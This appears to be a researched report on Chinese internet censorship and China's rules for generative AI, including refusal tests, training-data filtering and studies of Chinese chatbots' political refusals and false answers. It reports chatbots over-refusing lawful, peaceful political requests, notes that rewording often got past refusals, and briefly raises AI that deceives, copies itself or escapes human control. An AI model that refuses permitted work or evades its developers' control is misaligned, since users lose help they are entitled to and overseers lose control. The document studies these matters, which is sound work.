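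Free VPN access alone had very little effect. Nearly half the students never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. The quizzes led students to spend more time on these sites, and the effect lasted after the payments stopped. Around the 50th anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, which domestic media barely covered, students given the quizzes spent an average of 9 minutes on the New York Times site, compared with 2 minutes for students with access only, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019). They became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy, and about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access. Their roommates picked up a little of what they had learned, but not enough to inform the wider student body.

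So the firewall depended partly on people not realizing the value of what it blocked. Chen and Yang's simulations suggest that it would survive if many more students got free access, but might not if all of them also got the encouragement. Students at elite universities are not typical of China's population, but they are the people one would most expect to look for blocked information, which makes their lack of interest more striking.

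The system works less well when the government takes away something people already use. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days into large protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Roberts studied the effects in a 2018 paper, using posts location-tagged in mainland China. Daily Instagram users in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, and the 53% who remained needed a VPN to get access. One VPN app rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth. New Twitter accounts from the mainland increased by more than 600% on the day of the block.

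Most of these people wanted pictures of pop stars, but once past the firewall, some also read about politics. Blocked pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia got about 160,000 extra views on the day of the block, and interest rose in both Hong Kong and the Tiananmen crackdown. The Hong Kong protests probably don't explain the surge, because they had begun three days earlier without causing one, and Twitter use in Hong Kong did not jump. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) reports a similar effect from a crisis.

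The practical lesson for a government is to restrict a technology before people come to depend on it, which favors writing rules early. A cap on future AI models would therefore annoy the public less than withdrawing a chatbot they already use.

### The campaign against technology firms

The best evidence that Chinese leaders will sacrifice commercial value for control comes from 2020 and 2021. Regulators halted Ant Group's listing in November 2020, fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) the following April for abusing its market position, and moved against DiDi that summer. State media called video games "spiritual opium". Regulators then told game companies to stop focusing on profit and to reduce children's desire to play, as The Economist's *Welcome to ChatCCP* (2023) recounts.

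Officials wanted to control speech, but they also worried about monopoly, financial risk, personal data and how children spent their time. The campaign fell hardest on consumer businesses such as payments, shopping, games and taxis. The Economist found Chinese firms in image recognition and self-driving cars doing well in the same years, with plenty of public money, and some of them supplied tools of repression. The leaders apparently favoured technology that strengthened the state over technology that enriched entrepreneurs, and advanced AI falls mostly in the first group.

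The authorities also began easing the campaign against technology companies in late 2022. DiDi's apps returned to app stores in January 2023, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping publicly met a group of entrepreneurs that included Jack Ma. The campaign shows that the leadership can bear large losses for a year or two. It is weaker evidence that the leadership would accept a permanent limit on AI, because the losses would grow for as long as a rival kept developing the technology.

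### What the state gave up, and what it kept

China gave up foreign internet services, including some that scientists and businesses commonly use. The firewall blocks Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, along with nearly everything else Google offers. Roberts told the commission that Chinese scientists have complained that the firewall stifles innovation. She also cited a survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China in which 71% of American companies there said that blocked websites hurt their business.

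The state also spends heavily on control. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that "stability maintenance" cost 1,332 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,190 billion. The estimate covers public security in general, so censorship is only part of it.

But China never gave up the internet itself. In 2015 the State Council promised to spend $22 billion by 2020 on extending rural access, according to CSIS's *How Web-connected is China?*. Domestic companies supplied search engines and social media. The South China Morning Post's *How the internet has transformed China in the past 30 years* calls Tencent's first popular product a "thinly veiled clone" of a foreign chat program, and the company grew into a giant. By 2017 all ten of the most visited websites in China were domestic, compared with four of the top ten in Hong Kong.

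Blocking foreign services is therefore a doubtful example of sacrifice. Users and scientists lost something, but Chinese companies gained a protected market, and the US Trade Representative listed the firewall as a trade barrier in 2016. The blocking served both censorship and industrial policy. A cap on AI capability would put those goals in conflict, because it would hold back Alibaba as well as OpenAI and leave no market for a domestic substitute to fill.

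### Cyber sovereignty

China also tried to get other governments to accept "cyber sovereignty", its term for the idea that each state has authority over the internet inside its borders and that others should not interfere. The 2010 white paper (text in China Daily's *White paper on the Internet in China*, 2010) stated that "the Internet of various countries belongs to different sovereignties". At the time, the OpenNet Initiative's *China's White Paper on the Internet and Internet Sovereignty* described a cyberspace divided into little jurisdictions as hard to imagine, though it is easier to imagine now.

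In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code of conduct at the United Nations. Its provisions included cooperation between states to curb information that undermined another country's political or social stability. In a 2015 speech to China's World Internet Conference, Xi called for respect for cyber sovereignty as a principle. China wanted these international rules, but they would have confirmed what it was already doing at home, so its support for them is not evidence that it would accept a rule that limited the state itself.

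The doctrine is a fairly direct obstacle to verification, because a foreign inspector in a Chinese data centre is the kind of outside authority it rejects. But China has accepted outside judgment on trade. Clinton pointed out in 2000 that joining the WTO would expose some of China's most important decisions to an international body with binding dispute settlement. The leaders agreed because access to foreign markets was worth a great deal, and probably also because trade panels examine published laws and tariffs, not secret files. China might also accept an AI agreement if the benefits were comparable and inspectors needed to see little.

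### How far the analogy carries

If AI follows the same path as the internet, China will keep building it, place controls on top and resist anything that slows it down, as Schaefer forecast from the same history. China's internet filters turned out to be good, and the technology was highly valuable. Under the earlier inequality, a government in that position refuses a capability limit.

China's leaders usually layered controls onto the internet, but they were willing to shut it off when they judged that those controls had failed. After deadly riots in Urumqi in July 2009, the authorities cut the whole Xinjiang region off from the internet for about ten months. Xinjiang was poor and made up a small share of the national economy, so the shutdown cost the national economy little. It still suggests that the leaders layer controls onto a technology only while that approach works.

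China's approach to censoring the internet might not work for AI, because a chatbot produces the speech itself. The censors whom King and colleagues studied relied on bursts of posts about a shared event and had up to a day to act. A private conversation with a chatbot produces no such burst. Chatbots also remove some of the ignorance that protects the firewall, since a student who asks an innocent question about 1989 may learn something she would never have searched for. But a private answer doesn't gather a crowd, so if the censors' main purpose is still to stop crowds, a chatbot's answer on a banned topic should worry them less than a popular post would.

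Open-weight models also bypass the state's control of internet connections, because a downloaded copy runs offline, where no gateway can filter it. This may matter less for political speech than it seems, because the great majority of people would probably stay on approved services. Running a model at home takes equipment and know-how, and most students in Chen and Yang's study didn't read blocked news even with a free VPN that took a minute to install.

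A firewall would do much less against the misuse of AI. One that 5% of people can cross protects the Party well enough, because foreign newspapers threaten it only if very many people read them. But if a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, even a few users would be dangerous. A state that feared this would have to restrict the model's release or its capabilities, and the state's experience with the internet would help little.

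The analogy is weakest for AI that acts on its own. Platform liability works because executives fear fines and users fear losing their accounts. Such penalties can't deter software, though they can deter the company that runs it. China's leaders also had time to learn how to control the internet. Seven years passed between the 1996 decree and the firewall, and mistakes such as the Instagram block were embarrassing but did little harm. If an AI system escaped human control, they might not get a second attempt. Leaders who took that danger seriously would have a reason to slow down that they never had with the internet.

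## How does China restrict what AI systems may say?

China restricts what AI systems say mainly by holding companies responsible for it, much as it did with social media. Before a chatbot opens to the public, the company behind it has to screen the training data, compile a list of forbidden words, test the model on thousands of questions and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). After release, the company has to label the model's output, monitor what users type and report violations. These rules cover content and developers' duties, and none of them caps how powerful a model may be. Officials weakened one draft rule that came close to keeping chatbots off the market altogether.

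### From withdrawn chatbots to written rules

Chinese companies first dealt with unwelcome chatbots by switching them off. In August 2017, Tencent withdrew two chatbots from its QQ messaging service after one answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party.

China's first detailed rules on algorithms grew out of a dispute over Toutiao, a news app made by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, which used an algorithm to pick stories for each reader. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not instil values in its users. The Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, contradicted him the same month, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to stop offering Toutiao for three weeks. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Party objected because human editors, whom officials could hold responsible,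 had always decided which stories to feature, and Toutiao had handed that decision to software that followed readers' interests.

Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 make platforms adjust their lists of trending topics by hand to reflect government priorities. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning media that AI has generated or altered, followed in January 2023, mainly in response to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound.

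Both sets of rules changed during drafting for reasons unrelated to censorship. Advisers who worked on the recommendation rules told the Carnegie Endowment that a magazine exposé had prompted them to add protections for food-delivery riders, whose apps set such tight deadlines that some riders ran red lights. Tencent influenced the later rules by promoting "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement for "deepfake". This may have backfired, because regulators also adopted Tencent's broad definition of the term, which brought AI-generated text under the rules.

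Regulators finished the deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhang (2024) reports in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. ChatYuan, a Chinese rival, went offline the same month, soon after its launch. In April, the CAC published draft rules for chatbots.

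### The April draft and the July text

The changes to that draft are the clearest evidence of how Chinese officials weigh control over AI speech against AI development. The CAC published the draft alone on 11 April 2023. Three months later, it and six other government bodies issued the final Interim Measures, which were much less strict. The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

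| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Retraining | Prevent a forbidden answer from recurring, by retraining or similar means, within three months | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report it, with no retraining deadline |
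| Research and in-house use | No exemption | Exempt if the public cannot use the service |
| Security assessment | Every service offered to the public | Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that other laws do not cover | No fine of its own, but regulators can suspend a service |

The accuracy clause would have been the hardest to obey, since no developer could stop a chatbot from sometimes inventing facts. *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) warned that a literal reading of the draft would all but prohibit deployment. *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (Sun and Zeng) describes the final wording as a move from judging outcomes to judging conduct. A developer whose chatbot invented a court case would have broken the draft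 rule, but under the final rule a regulator would have to ask whether the developer had taken effective steps to prevent such errors.

The training-data clause changed in the same way. No company could guarantee the truth and objectivity of text from millions of websites, but companies can remove the worst sources and show how they did so, which is roughly what the final text requires.

The draft would have required companies to retrain their models within three months, in addition to filtering out forbidden answers. A filter can block a known phrase within hours, while retraining costs far more and still can't guarantee that the answer won't come back. The final text still mentions retraining as a way to correct a model, but it drops the deadline. It also adds a duty to report illegal content to the authorities.

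The exemption for research and in-house use may be the most important change. The final Measures don't apply to companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion published on the CAC's WeChat account that also supported letting these organisations supply the technology to one another. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* adds that news, publishing, film and the arts come under separate rules, which could be tighter.

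The Measures therefore don't apply to a model that the public can't use, even if it is far more capable than any on the market. Officials worried about dangerous capabilities would probably have covered such models too, since a model that could help design a weapon or evade its developers' control is dangerous before anyone releases it.

The final text hardly softened the political prohibitions. Both versions ban content that incites separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system. The final text drops a vague ban on content that might upset economic or social order, but it adds a ban on content that harms the nation's image and applies the prohibitions to users of AI services as well as providers.

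### Who pressed for the changes

Sun and Zeng think several changes came from feedback by companies and legal experts. They name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, Megvii, YITU and CloudWalk, along with research institutes linked to the industry ministry. Zhang puts more weight on the science ministry, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which are all responsible for promoting AI and which she describes as counterweights to the CAC. The final text cites a law on scientific and technological progress that the draft did not mention. Zhang concludes that officials who wanted to develop AI had gained an advantage over those who wanted strict controls. She quotes a Chinese legal scholar who called the failure to develop AI the biggest threat to national security.

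Most of the bargaining took place in private, so outsiders can't tell how much each group contributed. Elon Musk's warning probably didn't influence it, since, according to Sun and Zeng, the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, a week before he arrived in Beijing.

The softening shows that officials valued a domestic AI industry more than strict control over everything chatbots say, at least in mid-2023. But the CAC may have asked for more than it expected to get, since Chinese regulators have retreated from harsh drafts before. Zhang cites the e-commerce law, whose first draft had eight provisions on data protection, most of which disappeared after technology firms lobbied against them. The weak economy also helped the companies' case, and the final text might have been stricter in a stronger one. Youth unemployment passed 20% in June 2023, and investors were still nervous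 after the campaign against technology firms, which had wiped more than $1 trillion off their value. American restrictions on chip exports gave officials another reason to go easy on the industry.

O'Shaughnessy read the April draft as a sign that Beijing did not believe competition with the United States required unrestrained AI development. The July text weakens that interpretation. Officials kept the list of forbidden political content, but they were unwilling to go without public chatbots, so they dropped an accuracy rule that no model could have met.

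### From training data to filing

The Interim Measures set aims, and technical standards set numerical thresholds for meeting them. A national committee on cybersecurity standards released the first standard, TC260-003, in February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard with the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps nearly all of the thresholds (CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2026). Baidu and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei helped to write the tests for their own systems in both documents, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and DeepSeek joined them for the second.

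Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values, ranging from inciting subversion to spreading obscenity. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial offences such as infringing copyright, seven concern individual rights such as privacy, and two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

A company first checks a random sample from each source of training data, such as a website or a published dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use that source. It checks again after collection, then filters all the remaining data using methods that include keyword searches, human spot checks and classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories). For the assessment, people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least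 96% of them must be clean. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of the data it checks must be clean.

The 2024 document also included a sentence barring companies from training on anything the state blocks online. That sentence is missing from the 2025 standard's section on data sources. A more detailed standard on training data became final in April 2025, but according to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, CSET's translation of the draft, CSET had found no public copy of the full final text.

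The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and companies should update it every week. Each of the eight core-values risks needs at least 200 keywords, and each kind of discrimination needs at least 100. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so companies choose most of the list. The standards set no minimum for the other 14 risks, which include privacy and copyright.

The company next prepares a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, which it should update monthly. It puts at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model, and at least 90% of the unfiltered answers must be free of every listed risk. People judge the answers in one round and software judges them in another. A company can therefore pass even if one in ten answers breaks the rules, whereas the April 2023 draft made no allowance for error.

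A separate test checks whether the model refuses the right questions. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests it on at least 300 from each set. Of those tested, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

The questions a model should answer include at least 20 on each of several subjects, including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". This stops a company from avoiding risk by having its model refuse anything about Chinese politics. If a bank of 500 questions had 20 on the political system and 20 on history, a model that refused both subjects would refuse 8% of the bank, or about 24 questions in a sample of 300, and fail the test.

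The cap on refusals limits the state's own censorship. Social media platforms have good reason to delete too much, but a chatbot company whose model refuses too much fails the standard. The motive is probably partly commercial, since few people want a chatbot that keeps declining to answer, but the state may also want chatbots to spread propaganda. A model that won't discuss the martyrs can't teach the official account of them, and the 2024 document tells companies to guide their models towards "positive" content. The cap discourages companies from refusing harmless questions, but it gives nobody a right to an answer that the Party dislikes.

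Companies write their own question banks and may carry out the assessment themselves, so they could pick easy questions. The 2024 document requires managers, including the company's legal representative, to sign the assessment report, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the more demanding parts of the 2025 standard, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

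The company then files with the authorities. Haldanes, a Hong Kong law firm, describes two tracks, one for certain kinds of algorithm and one for generative AI services. Zhang regards the system as licensing, because a service that could shape public opinion has to pass a security assessment before launch. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had completed filings and "received approval" by 4 September 2023, within three weeks of the Measures taking effect. Under the 2024 document, companies that build on another firm's model should use one already on file. In practice, this keeps unregistered foreign models out of Chinese public services.

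### Labels, monitoring and enforcement

Once a service is public, the company has to label what the service produces. The deep synthesis rules already required a conspicuous label on material that might mislead people, and the Interim Measures applied those rules to images and video from generative AI. Broader rules that took effect in September 2025 also cover text, and they require hidden labels in a file's data as well as visible ones. The labels help people recognise fakes, but they also make content traceable, which makes it easier for the state to track and punish people who spread undesirable material, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Magzter.

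Companies must also monitor their users. TC260-003 called for measures such as suspending anyone who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company set and announce its own limit. The Interim Measures also require companies to keep records of illegal use and report it to the authorities, which gives users reason to censor themselves even in private conversations with an AI system.

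The 2025 standard adds rules for models that run on a user's own device. The provider has to install a keyword filter, keep safety logs and send updates whenever the device goes online. This gives the state some control over offline models, which it can't restrict by controlling internet connections. But the standard applies to service providers, so it does little to restrict someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

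Regulators still write rules for one kind of product at a time. In December 2025 the CAC proposed rules for AI companions, which are chatbots that imitate a human personality. The draft would require providers to warn users about excessive use and to step in when users show signs of addiction, and it repeats the usual bans on content that endangers national security. The existing system suits AI agents less well because agents carry out tasks, such as sending messages or buying goods, and the 31 risks mostly describe content. Sheehan reported in 2023 that the State Council planned to start work on a comprehensive AI law that year. DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026) found in January 2026 that China still had no such law.

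The authorities enforce their rules. Zhang reports that Apple had to remove more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese app store shortly before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. In 2025 the authorities announced that they had removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content during three months of an enforcement campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*.

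That figure shows effort more than success, because the extract doesn't give the total amount of AI-generated content online or the share of removed material that was political. "Illegal or harmful" could include fraud and pornography. The figure probably counts material that people had already posted, which censors can delete much like any other post, so it is little evidence of how often chatbots give forbidden answers in private.

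Chinese officials disagree about how tightly to restrict AI. According to the same extract, the authorities have formally classified AI as a major potential threat. Yet Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), summarising the Journal's reporting, describes some officials as reluctant to regulate too much in case China falls into "second-tier status" behind the United States. The two camps of 2023 evidently still existed at the end of 2025. Neither report suggests that the reluctant officials object to censorship itself, and their worry about holding back Chinese AI would apply at least as strongly to a limit on its capabilities.

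### Which rules would matter without censorship

Many of these requirements would be useful in a country that censored nothing. The table sorts the main ones by kind.

| Requirement | Kind of constraint | Use apart from censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Political prohibitions and keyword lists | Content rule | Little, except against material such as terrorist propaganda |
| Refusal tests | Content rule | The same method could test whether a model refuses to help build a weapon |
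| Records of where training data came from | Developer duty | Helps to trace privacy breaches and tampered data |
| Assessment before release and after major updates | Developer duty | Gives companies a chance to find dangerous behaviour early |
| Checks for backdoors, meaning hidden flaws that an attacker can exploit | Developer duty | Protects against sabotage |
| Labelling | Developer duty | Helps people to recognise fraud and fakes |
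| Cooperation with government inspections | Developer duty | Lets regulators investigate an accident |

The final Interim Measures made the duty to cooperate with inspections stricter in one respect. The draft called for companies to describe their data and algorithms. The final text requires them to explain these to inspectors and to provide technical and data support, which Sun and Zeng interpret as handing over the actual training data and algorithms. Inspectors must keep what they learn confidential. These rules make Chinese AI companies fairly open to their own government but give foreign inspectors no access.

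So far, regulators have used this system mostly to control content. Core-values and discrimination risks account for 17 of the 31 risks, but all the minimum quotas for keywords and for questions a model must refuse apply to those 17. The main question bank must also include at least 50 questions on each of them, compared with 20 on each of the others. The developer duties apply only where the Measures do, so a company that keeps a powerful model for its own use does not have to give the CAC any of these assessments.

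One sentence in TC260-003 addressed risks beyond content. It told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy or modify itself, and to watch for AI being used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. None of the 31 risks covers these dangers directly, so a company could pass every numerical test without checking for them. The main text of the 2025 standard omits this sentence, although the same committee discusses such dangers in a separate, non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. Regulators could add these dangers to the binding tests fairly easily, since companies already know how to build a question bank and file the results.

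## What does censorship cost an AI system, and what does AI give the censor?

Political content rules could make an AI system refuse to answer, answer falsely, or lose general ability, so that it writes worse code or reasons less well. Researchers have measured refusals and false answers in Chinese models fairly thoroughly, and both are common on political questions. A loss of general ability would matter more to a government deciding whether to limit AI, because the government would have to choose between obedient systems and powerful ones. Indirect evidence suggests this loss is small. AI also gives police and censors new tools, although fear makes some of these tools less accurate.

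### Three places to censor a model

The damage probably depends on when a developer censors the model. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, compare three stages. Removing text before training is the most expensive, because changing anything means training a new model. It also has the deepest effect, since a model can't repeat a fact it never read unless someone supplies it later. Further training of a finished model takes less computing power and has a shallower effect. Filters that check questions and answers as the model runs need little computing power or skill and leave the model unchanged.

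Chinese companies work at more than one of these stages. Ball and Hackemann cite a Financial Times account in which companies begin by filtering problematic material out of the training data. They also cite a report that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) expects each company to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the refusal prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Party. These numbers are far above the minimums in the published standards, so companies may face a heavier burden than those standards would require.

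Ball and Hackemann's main point is that other people develop most of the tools censors need. The training methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, and safety researchers worldwide are improving those methods for their own reasons.

### What the models refuse

Jennifer Pan, who studied deleted posts with King and Roberts, has since tested chatbots with Xu. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the pair asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked most of the models each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

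When the researchers asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. DeepSeek dated from 2025 and the other three Chinese models from 2023.

Pan and Xu conclude that the gap probably exists because companies restrict answers to comply with the rules, though their study can't prove it. The text the models learned from might also contribute, since Chinese websites contain little about banned subjects. But if that were the main cause, Chinese models should have refused much less often in English, and the difference between languages was far smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Weaker technology or different customers could also play a part, but the two groups behaved much more alike on 30 less sensitive questions, about matters such as regulations and historical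 events. ChatGLM, the most forthcoming of the four, was a version from before the Interim Measures took effect, which fits Pan and Xu's conclusion, but its academic background might explain its openness equally well.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a broader study, found less dramatic numbers. The researchers asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and only 3.3% of the 156,486 responses were refusals. A low average is expected because most politicians aren't taboo anywhere. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others, and two Russian models refused most about Russians. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most about people from the United States and other rich countries. Companies in democracies also have their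 models avoid domestic politics, so a refusal alone doesn't prove state censorship.

The best evidence that Chinese models follow the state's priorities comes from an experiment that changed only the place names in requests. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, for a total of 216 prompts. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

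| Developers | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do so for Chinese cities and recommended official channels instead.

The Chinese models also refused to help organise people more often than they refused to help express an opinion. Among requests that supported the government, they refused 23.6% of those for opinions and 53.7% of those for mobilisation. Among requests that opposed it, the rates were 41.7% and 65.7%. King and colleagues had found that human censors made much the same distinction on social media in 2011.

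The models apply that line crudely, however. They refused over 40% of requests that criticised the government without organising anybody. Three of the four could tell the difference: when Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the same requests, they correctly classified such criticism as harmless in this sense 95% of the time. Developers may be cautious because a company has more to fear from a forbidden answer than from an unnecessary refusal. These refusals deprive the ruler of useful information. In Lorentzen's model, complaints help the central government catch bad officials. The government receives fewer complaints if chatbots won't help people write them.

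Two results call for caution. The effect of setting a request in China was about 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English, partly because the models gave more evasive answers without openly refusing. These made up 23% of political responses in Chinese and 2% in English. Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with equally harmful non-political ones to test whether Chinese models are especially restrictive about politics in general. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for political requests, but randomly relabelling the models would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time. The experiment with place names doesn't depend on that comparison. Rewording a refused request often got an answer, so the refusals deter casual users much more than determined ones.

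### False answers and omissions

A false answer can serve a censor better than a refusal, because the user may not notice. Pan and Xu counted a response as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. DeepSeek gave such responses about 22% of the time. The other Chinese models had lower rates, down to about 8%, and the American models they checked ranged from 6% to 10%. False answers therefore distinguish Chinese models from American ones less consistently than refusals do.

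Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question. Others avoided the subject, as when a model answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". A few were made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A developer could have trained a model to say that, but models also make this kind of mistake about people who hardly appear in their training data.

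Omissions are harder to measure because someone must decide what a full answer would contain. Noels and colleagues used the other models as the standard, counting an omission when a model left out praise or an accusation that at least 80% of the others included. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but left a lot out by this measure. The standard is weak, however, because the models agreed on an accusation of crime for only nine of 57 Chinese figures, and most of the models setting the standard were Western.

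Censorship also changes what models learn before anyone tunes them. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They trained one set on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and another on Chinese-language Wikipedia. The two sets linked democracy, freedom and collective action to very different adjectives. Software built on the Baidu Baike embeddings would inherit their associations even if its developer had no interest in politics.

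Foreign developers train on some of the same text. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that matched Chinese state media against CulturaX, a public training dataset, and identified more than three million Chinese-language documents there for its analysis. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it tested. Noels and colleagues cite earlier work in which Western models avoided subjects banned in China when users wrote in the simplified characters used on the mainland, but not in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Chinese censorship therefore affects foreign models too, so it puts Chinese developers at less of a disadvantage than it seems to. None of this shows that Beijing set out to manipulate American companies.

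### Does censorship make a model worse at other work?

Some people expected censorship to damage a model's abilities well beyond politics. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024) warned that censoring text before training could limit a model's intellectual capacity or even "completely obliterate it". It argued that a model learns to recognise bad material by seeing some, and that training on a narrow selection of text leaves it fragile when given unfamiliar material. It added that authoritarian governments often have trouble developing accurate models.

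That forecast has proved inaccurate. According to Pan and Xu, DeepSeek-R1 matched the most advanced American models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, though they trail the strongest American systems by some months. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* had already judged the leading Chinese models to be close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship.

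Chinese AI's lag of some months is a rough upper estimate of how far censorship has set it back, and American restrictions on chip exports probably account for a good part of that lag. Chinese developers might have advantages that hide a larger loss, but the lag would be longer if censorship had crippled the industry.

The forecast probably failed because it was about the most drastic method. The same text says a government determined to censor would do better to wait until after training, which is when Chinese companies do much of their censoring. The forbidden subjects are also a small part of what a model learns, so a developer can delete every mention of the Tiananmen protests without removing any computer code or geometry proofs.

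Comparing countries is a poor way to measure the capability lost to censorship. A better test would take one partly trained model, tune two copies identically except for the political material, and compare them on programming and mathematics. If the censored copy did as well as the other, censorship would reduce capability only on politics. Pan and Xu's 30 less sensitive questions are a weak substitute for this test because they are still about China rather than programming. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these questions, and their answers were about as long as the American models' answers.

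Censorship does cause some smaller problems outside politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Ball and Hackemann note that in 2023 the authorities blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers around the world share models and datasets. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that censorship always has an economic cost because it makes information more expensive to get, including for engineers. But the compliance work hasn't deterred companies. According to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, 611 generative AI services had completed the compulsory registration by November 2025.

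### What facial recognition gave the police

AI has probably helped the Chinese state prevent protests, and the state's purchases of it have helped Chinese companies grow. The evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition, an older kind of AI that matches camera images to identities. The study combined records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 companies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province requested a system covering at least 30 million people.

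Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. A growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether unrest caused the purchases. Weather affects whether people go out to protest but has no obvious connection with a police force's software budget. Police made similar purchases after unrest that the weather predicted. The same places also bought more high-resolution cameras. Police agencies that acquired more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and shifted their hiring towards skilled desk jobs, so they were probably using the systems.

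The researchers then tested whether facial recognition reduced unrest. They measured how much protest-friendly weather raised unrest in each area. A direct comparison of places with and without the technology would have been misleading, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Such weather raised unrest less where police had already acquired more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from police use of the technology rather than the area's wealth.

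The count of protests comes from news reports, a possible weakness in a country that censors news. Beraja and colleagues reply that the authorities generally don't target reports of local unrest, and that counts from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, are very similar. But King and colleagues found that censors deleted posts about protests more than any other kind. If police forces that buy AI also get better at keeping protests out of the news, some of the measured drop in unrest would come from protests going unreported.

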